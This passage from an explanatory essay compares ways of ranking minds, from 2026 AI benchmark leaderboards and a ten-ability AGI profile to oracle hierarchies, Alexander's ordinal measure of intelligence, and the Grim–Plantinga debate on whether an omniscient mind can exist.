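Astra also set a record of 170 for mathematics. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis (2026), which chooses its own tests, had the two models tied for first on 9 September.

Epoch AI regularly adds new results, which changes the scores. By late October, Mantell and Stewart had given Fable 5.1 a score of 166, and Astra was tied with Claude Opus 5.5 for first place. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174, ahead of Astra's 169.

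A new version of the method also estimates how likely one model is to be more capable than another. Bogaart and colleagues put the probability at 72% for Astra over Opus 5.5 and 99% for Astra over Fable 5.1. These figures measure uncertainty about the models' positions on the scale, assuming the scale is the right one. They don't mean that Astra would beat Fable 5.1 on 99% of tasks, and software engineering was an exception in September.

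OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked it second overall to Fable 5.2, but it beat Fable 5.2 in scientific research workflows, in building interactive 3D scenes (1,318 points to 1,271) and in a robotics test (79 to 75). The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol scored only 57 on the overall index but also beat Fable 5.2 in robotics, with 78. Fable 5.2 remained ahead in physics reasoning and factual knowledge.

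Developers' own figures contain similar reversals. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) quotes a table from Anthropic in which Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scores higher than Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on AutomationBench (53.9% to 51.4%), although Carbon ranks lower on Artificial Analysis's overall index.

A model's rank can also depend on how much computation it uses. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, notes that Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis index only at its maximum effort setting. One setting lower, the leading models all tie at 62. Mowshowitz also describes GPT-6.2 Astra as having very high intelligence and very low wisdom, because it solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wanted. This is one writer's judgement, but if understanding a request should count as part of intelligence, a ranking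 based on well-specified problems leaves out something important.

A high score on an index also doesn't guarantee success at ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two at the top of its index.

### A profile of ten abilities

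Another approach is to report the separate scores. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take ten broad abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used classification of human mental abilities, and give each a maximum of 10 points.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
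|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 does at least as well as GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so it ranks higher under any positive weights. This comparison makes a single scale look more natural than it is, because successive models from one developer may improve on almost every ability, while rival models released at about the same time are more likely to have different strengths.

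The total also obscures the most striking score in the profile, a zero for storing long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that even a system with a total of 90% could have a form of amnesia. When we add the scores, we assume that strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. Multiplying them would give both models a total of 0.

The equal weights are a convention, and the list of abilities comes from research on people, so it would omit any ability that no person has. As on Chojecki's scale, results above the target add nothing to the score, so the profile can't rank machines that surpass an educated adult in every ability.

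### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

In December 2025 the computer scientist Yann LeCun said in an interview that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that people are highly specialised and think they are general only because they can't imagine most of the problems they can't solve. He pointed out that people are poor at chess compared with computers.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but argued that brains and large AI models are approximate Turing machines, able in principle to learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He found it remarkable that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess at all.

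LeCun answered that the disagreement was largely about vocabulary, since he objected to using "general" to mean "human-level". He agreed that a trained person with unlimited pens and paper is Turing-complete, but said that such a person would be hopelessly inefficient at most problems. He supported this with a calculation:

1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each carries a 0 or a 1, there are 2^1,000,000 possible images.
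2. A visual task that sorts images into "yes" and "no" assigns one of two answers to each image. There are 2 to the power 2^1,000,000 such tasks.
3. A brain has about 10¹⁴ connections. If 32 bits describe each one, there are at most 2 to the power 3.2 × 10¹⁵ different brains.
4. Brains can therefore perform only a vanishingly small share of the possible tasks.

The arithmetic is right, but almost all of these tasks follow no pattern. Specifying one requires listing the answer for every image, which would take far more bits than Lloyd's estimate for the whole universe. No physical mind could perform more than a tiny share of these tasks. The calculation shows that no finite mind is good at everything, but not that people are more specialised than other minds.

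Hassabis's argument, like Deutsch's, leaves out how long the learning takes. Hassabis's standard and LeCun's can also rank the same pair in opposite orders. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match, ranks above him in efficiency at chess but below him in the range of things it could learn, because it couldn't learn to do anything else.

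## Whether a greatest mind exists at all

Even if some rule could rank every pair of minds, the ranking might have no greatest member. By Putnam's diagonal argument, for every computable predictor there is a better one, and no computable policy reaches the highest Legg–Hutter score. In both cases an uncomputable mind ranks above all the computable ones, so including uncomputable minds might yield a greatest mind.

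### Minds that can consult an oracle

In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers every question of some kind correctly. Alan Turing introduced the idea in 1939. An oracle for the halting problem says whether a given program will ever stop, which no program can do for every case. The argument that oracles leave minds without a top has three premises:

1. A mind with a halting oracle outperforms every computable mind on some tasks.
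2. A mind with a stronger oracle outperforms the first mind in the same way.
3. Every oracle has a stronger one above it.

The argument for the first premise uses an exam with one question for each program: does it ever stop? The mind with the oracle gets every answer right. Every computable mind gets infinitely many wrong, because if it got only finitely many wrong, a finite table could correct them, and the corrected program would solve the halting problem. On other tasks, the mind with the oracle can imitate any computable mind, so it never has to do worse.

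The exam has to be endless. If it covered only a billion programs, a computable mind could get full marks with just 30 extra bits of information, giving the number of those programs that eventually stop. It would run them all in parallel until that many had stopped, then answer that the rest never will.

The second premise repeats the halting problem for programs that can consult the first oracle. The proof that no program solves the original problem also shows that no program using the first oracle can always determine whether such a program ever stops, though a second oracle can.

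The first oracle could settle Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A program could check these numbers in turn and stop at a counterexample, and the oracle could determine whether the program ever stops. Nobody knows an equally direct way to use this oracle to determine whether infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. But a program could query it on whether any such pair lies above 1, then above 2, and so on, and stop at the first "no". The second oracle could determine whether that program ever stops.

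A third oracle determines whether programs that use the second will halt, and so on. Combining all the numbered oracles into one device doesn't complete the series, because programs that consult the combined device have a halting problem that it can't solve. The order is also only partial, since the logicians Stephen Kleene and Emil Post proved in 1954 that there are pairs of oracles where neither lets a program compute all of the other's answers.

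The argument works only if the tasks get harder as the minds get more powerful. The Legg–Hutter score uses only computable environments, and no computable environment could mark the halting exam, because marking it requires computing the answers. A program with the first oracle could compute a nearly optimal version of AIXI, because that version is limit computable. All the later oracles together could therefore raise the score only slightly.

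### The reply that only physical minds count

One could reply that only physically possible minds count and that none of them has an oracle. This reply relies on the physical Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a computer program could simulate any physical process to any desired accuracy. The thesis is a claim about nature, not a theorem, though nobody has observed a process that violates it.

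General relativity gives some reason for doubt. In the standard solution of Einstein's equations for a rotating black hole, a traveller who falls in can receive signals from all of the infinite future outside in a finite time by the traveller's own clock. A computer left outside could run a program forever and send a signal only if the program stopped. If no signal had arrived by the end of that finite time, the traveller would know that the program never stops. But most physicists doubt that real black holes have such an interior, and the computer would need unlimited memory and energy.

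Even if the thesis is true, it doesn't establish that a greatest mind exists. It limits physical minds to computable ones, and any computable mind could score higher on the halting exam with a few more correct answers built in. The reply therefore also has to assume a limit on how much memory a physical mind can have. Bekenstein's formula limits memory only for a given size and energy. If the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating, only a finite amount of matter is within reach of any one place, which might provide that limit. If a mind could keep gathering matter forever, there might always be a larger, better mind.

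The reply also narrows the question to minds that the actual laws of physics allow. Someone asking about the greatest possible mind may not want the answer to depend on which laws happen to hold.

### Counting past the whole numbers

*Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (Alexander, 2019) ranks minds by what they know instead of what they do. Its scale uses ordinals, which extend the whole numbers into the infinite. After 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on comes ω, the smallest ordinal greater than every whole number. Next come ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, and then ω·2, the smallest ordinal greater than all of those. In the same way, ω² follows ω, ω·2, ω·3 and so on, and ω^ω follows ω, ω², ω³ and so on. There is no largest ordinal, because adding 1 always gives a larger one.

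Alexander connects ordinals with minds through programs that print other programs. A program counts as a notation if everything it prints is also a notation. It stands for the smallest ordinal greater than the ordinals of all the programs it prints.

| What the program prints | Its ordinal |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| The program for 0 | 1 |
| The program for 1 | 2 |
| The programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on, forever | ω |
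| The program for ω | ω + 1 |
| The programs for ω, ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, forever | ω·2 |

Suppose an agent is shut in an empty room and told to spend eternity listing the programs it knows to be ordinal notations. Its score is the smallest ordinal greater than every ordinal those programs denote. An agent that recognised only the programs for 0, 1 and 2 would score 3, and one that recognised only the programs for the whole numbers would score ω.

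The agents are highly idealised. Everything they know is true, they know all the logical consequences of what they know, and some program could list all their knowledge.

Alexander argues that climbing this scale takes intelligence. Going from ω + 1 to ω + 2 is mechanical, but replacing the endless series with a single program for ω·2 means noticing a pattern and generalising it. He conjectures that each such leap requires more intelligence than the ones before. He also compares his measure to an IQ test, which gives everyone a place on one scale even though intelligence probably has no such order. A brilliant engineer who had never thought about infinity might do badly on Alexander's measure.

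No agent in Alexander's class has the highest score. For any agent, some program P prints all the notations the agent knows. Everything P prints is a notation, so P is one too, and its ordinal equals the agent's score. The agent can't know that P is a notation, because its score would then be greater than itself. Another agent could know everything the first one knows and also that P is a notation, so it would have a higher score.

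The scores have a ceiling, the Church–Kleene ordinal. There are only as many programs as whole numbers, so some ordinals have no program, and the Church–Kleene ordinal is the smallest of these. An uncomputable agent that knew every notation would reach this score, and no agent could exceed it. As with the Legg–Hutter score, the measure has a top scorer only if the class includes uncomputable minds.

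### Designers and the successors they endorse

Counting down through the ordinals always ends, even though counting up never does. From ω, the first step down lands on some whole number. If that number is a million, at most a million more steps remain. From ω·2, every way down eventually drops below ω and then ends in the same way. The fractions 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on go down forever. This can't happen with ordinals because every nonempty collection of them has a smallest member, and an endless descent would have none.

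This has a consequence for agents that design other agents. In Alexander's terms, A totally endorses B if A knows B's code and knows that everything B knows is true. He proves that A must then have a higher score than B:

1. A knows B's code, so A can write a program P that prints every notation B would ever list.
2. A knows that B is truthful, so A knows that everything P prints is a notation.
3. A knows the rule that such a program is itself a notation, so A knows that P is one.
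4. P's ordinal is B's score, and A's score is greater than the ordinal of any notation A knows.

A doesn't have to run B's code to do this, so it makes no difference if B would be too expensive to simulate.

If each agent in a series designs and totally endorses the next, the scores fall with every generation, so the series must end. Alexander concludes that an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described is far from certain, even if machines become very advanced. His theorem also applies to self-modification if the agent knows the code and truthfulness of the version it will become. An agent can print an exact copy of itself, but it can't totally endorse the copy, because it would then totally endorse itself, which an earlier theorem of William Reinhardt rules out.

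Alexander (2020), in *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, describes a way round the theorem. Two agents could each write half of a successor's code and keep that half secret from the other. If they trusted each other, both could trust the successor, but neither would know its full code, so it could outrank them both. He compares this with a principle that Darwin defended, that no line of organisms can continue forever through single-parent reproduction alone. But if a single agent had designed both partners and could work out the successor's code and truthfulness, the successor would still score below that agent.

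The theorem has little bearing on practical ability. Alexander accepts that a successor may be faster and better at solving problems than its designer, even though it scores lower. Total endorsement is also a demanding condition. A designer that was 99% sure of its successor's truthfulness, perhaps after long testing, would not meet it, so the successor could still rank higher under the theorem.

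A successor may also learn things after its designer has finished it. Alexander answers that the successor will have made only finitely many observations by any given time, and that one could tell the designer what they were before comparing the two. The designer would then rank higher, but this doesn't show that it would rank higher without being told.

### The Archimedean trap

Legg and Hutter score agents with real numbers, the ordinary numbers on a number line. Alexander (2020) argues in *The Archimedean trap* that real numbers may be unable to represent intelligence accurately. Real numbers have the Archimedean property, which means that a sequence of them that rises by at least 0.5 each time eventually passes every real number.

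Real numbers may not be able to measure the intelligence of all minds. Alexander's 2019 paper describes a hypothetical master agent that forever designs new agents, each significantly more intelligent than the last, but deliberately keeps them all significantly less intelligent than itself. Real numbers can't represent this if every significant difference in intelligence must be at least some fixed amount, but ordinals can, with 1, 2, 3 and so on for the designed agents and ω for the master.

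Running times are an undisputed example of the same structure. Programs that take n, n², n³ and so on steps for an input of size n form an endless series, each significantly slower than the last. A program that takes 2ⁿ steps is slower than any one of them once n is large enough. For example, 2ⁿ is greater than n¹⁰ for every n from 59 onward.

Real numbers can still put the minds in the right order. The designed agents could score 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, and the master could score 1. But all the improvements after the tenth agent would total less than 0.001, so they would look negligible. On any scale from 0 to 1, at most 101 minds can be at least 0.01 apart.

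In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Hutter suggests that people may already be fairly close to the upper limit on intelligence, AIXI's score. Machines with enormous computing power would then be more intelligent than people, but not incomprehensibly so. If Alexander is right, a small difference in score wouldn't support that conclusion, because it might include an endless series of significant improvements.

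The same problem can arise with the rewards that define the score. In another of Alexander's examples, a red button always pays 1. A blue button pays an infinite reward on its first, second, fourth and eighth presses and on every later power of two, and nothing on other presses. Suppose a designer must use real numbers and replaces the infinite reward with a million. After blue press 1,048,576, the next blue reward is another 1,048,576 presses away, and pressing red that many times pays more. The agent will switch to red, although by the original rewards it should keep pressing blue.

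Alexander shows that real numbers cannot accurately measure structures like these, but claims only that intelligence is plausibly one of them. If someone doubts that the master agent could stay significantly ahead of every agent in an endless series of significant improvements, they have no reason to reject real numbers as a measure of intelligence.

### A mind that knows every truth

Another way to define the greatest mind is as one that knows every truth. Philosophers of religion call such a mind omniscient.

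In *Logic and Limits of Knowledge and Truth*, Grim (1988) first considers an ideal knower that works like a formal system, with ordinary rules of inference and axioms that a program can list. If the knower is consistent and knows basic arithmetic, then by Gödel's theorem there is an arithmetical truth that it doesn't know. Adding that truth to the axioms produces a new system with its own missing truth, and adding an infinite list of missing truths still leaves some out if a program can produce the list. Grim notes that a believer in God can avoid this problem by saying that God's mind doesn't work like a formal system.

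His other argument makes no assumption about how the mind works. It uses Georg Cantor's theorem that every set has more subsets than members:

1. Suppose that there is a set T of all truths.
2. For each subset of T, there is a separate truth about that subset, such as whether a particular truth belongs to it.
3. There are therefore at least as many truths as there are subsets of T.
4. By Cantor's theorem, there are more subsets of T than members of T.
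5. There are therefore more truths than T contains, so T was not the set of all truths.
6. What an omniscient mind knew would be a set of all truths, so there can be no omniscient mind.

A small example shows why Cantor's theorem holds. Suppose T has only three members, a, b and c, and a is paired with {a, b}, b with {c}, and c with the empty set. Collecting the members that don't belong to the set they are paired with gives {b, c}, which is not paired with any member. The same method finds an unpaired subset for any pairing, even if T is infinite, because if some member d were paired with the collected set, d would belong to that set exactly when it didn't.

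### Plantinga's reply

*Truth, Omniscience, and Cantorian Arguments* (Plantinga and Grim, 1993) is a long correspondence debating this argument. Alvin Plantinga accepted that there is probably no set of all truths but rejected the sixth step. An omniscient mind knows every true proposition and believes no false ones, and this description involves no set. People can say that every proposition is either true or not true without assuming a set of all propositions. Similarly, mathematicians say that every set has subsets, although standard set theory has no set of all sets.

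Grim answered with a version that uses properties instead of sets. He starts with any property that supposedly belongs to all truths and nothing else, and calls the things that have it t's. If we pair each t with a property that applies to some of the t's or to none, Cantor's method always yields a property that was left out, that of being a t to which its paired property doesn't apply. There are therefore more such properties than t's. There is a separate truth about each of these properties, so there are also more truths than t's, and the original property doesn't belong to all truths.

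Plantinga replied that the property produced by the recipe may not exist. He finds its existence much less obvious than the principle that every proposition is true or not true, so when the two conflict, he gives up the property. Grim objected that one would then have to call the recipe's product something else, such as a mere condition. There is a separate truth about each condition too, so the same argument applies to conditions.

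Plantinga also objected that Grim's argument undermines itself. Its conclusion implies that no proposition is about all propositions. But at least one of its premises has to be about all propositions, so if the conclusion were true, that premise wouldn't exist. Grim granted that he could not state his conclusion as a general truth, but said he could still take any particular candidate for an omniscient mind and show that it misses something. Plantinga doubted even this, because the premises about a particular candidate still refer indirectly to all propositions.

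They agreed that they faced a clash of strong intuitions. Later philosophers have taken Plantinga's side or found other faults. Lembke (2012) considers Plantinga's refutation decisive. Catterson (2023), in *Truth without truths*, argues that being a truth isn't a legitimate sortal property (roughly, one that marks out things one can count).

If Plantinga is right and such a mind is possible, it is a greatest knower, since no other mind could know a truth that it doesn't. But his reply defends the description without showing that anything could fit it. He also suggested defining omniscience as the maximal degree of knowledge instead. Grim pointed out that for every degree of knowledge there may be a greater one, and Plantinga accepted that this was possible.

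### Restrictions that restore a top

The three arguments all work by constructing, for any given mind, a question about its own oracle, notations or knowledge that it can't answer. A restriction can make a greatest mind possible again by excluding either the better mind from the class or the question from the test.

| Restriction | What is at the top |
|---|---|
| Only programs of at most l bits, with any total ranking | At least one of those programs |
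| Only computable environments, with a fixed prior and discounting | AIXI, which is uncomputable |
| The same, with a fixed lifetime | Some computable policy |
| Only truths that one fixed language can express | A mind that knows all of them |

The last restriction blocks Grim's argument at its second step. Every sentence of a written language is a finite string of symbols, so there are only as many sentences as whole numbers. An infinite set of true sentences has far more subsets than there are whole numbers, so most of those subsets have no sentence about them in the language. The set of true sentences in the language of arithmetic exists, but by Gödel's theorem no program can list it, so a mind that knew all of those sentences would be uncomputable.

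Restricting the class to computable minds does not guarantee a greatest one, and it can remove one that the wider class had, as it does with AIXI and the knower of every notation. Limiting program length makes the class finite, so even Alexander's measure would have a maximum.

But no program could find Alexander's highest-scoring agent for every l. If one could, a second program could print all the notations that these agents know, for l = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The second program would also be a notation, and its ordinal would be at least as high as all their scores. Yet some agent of finite length knows that the second program is a notation and so scores higher than all of them, which contradicts the assumption that the first program found the best agent of every length.
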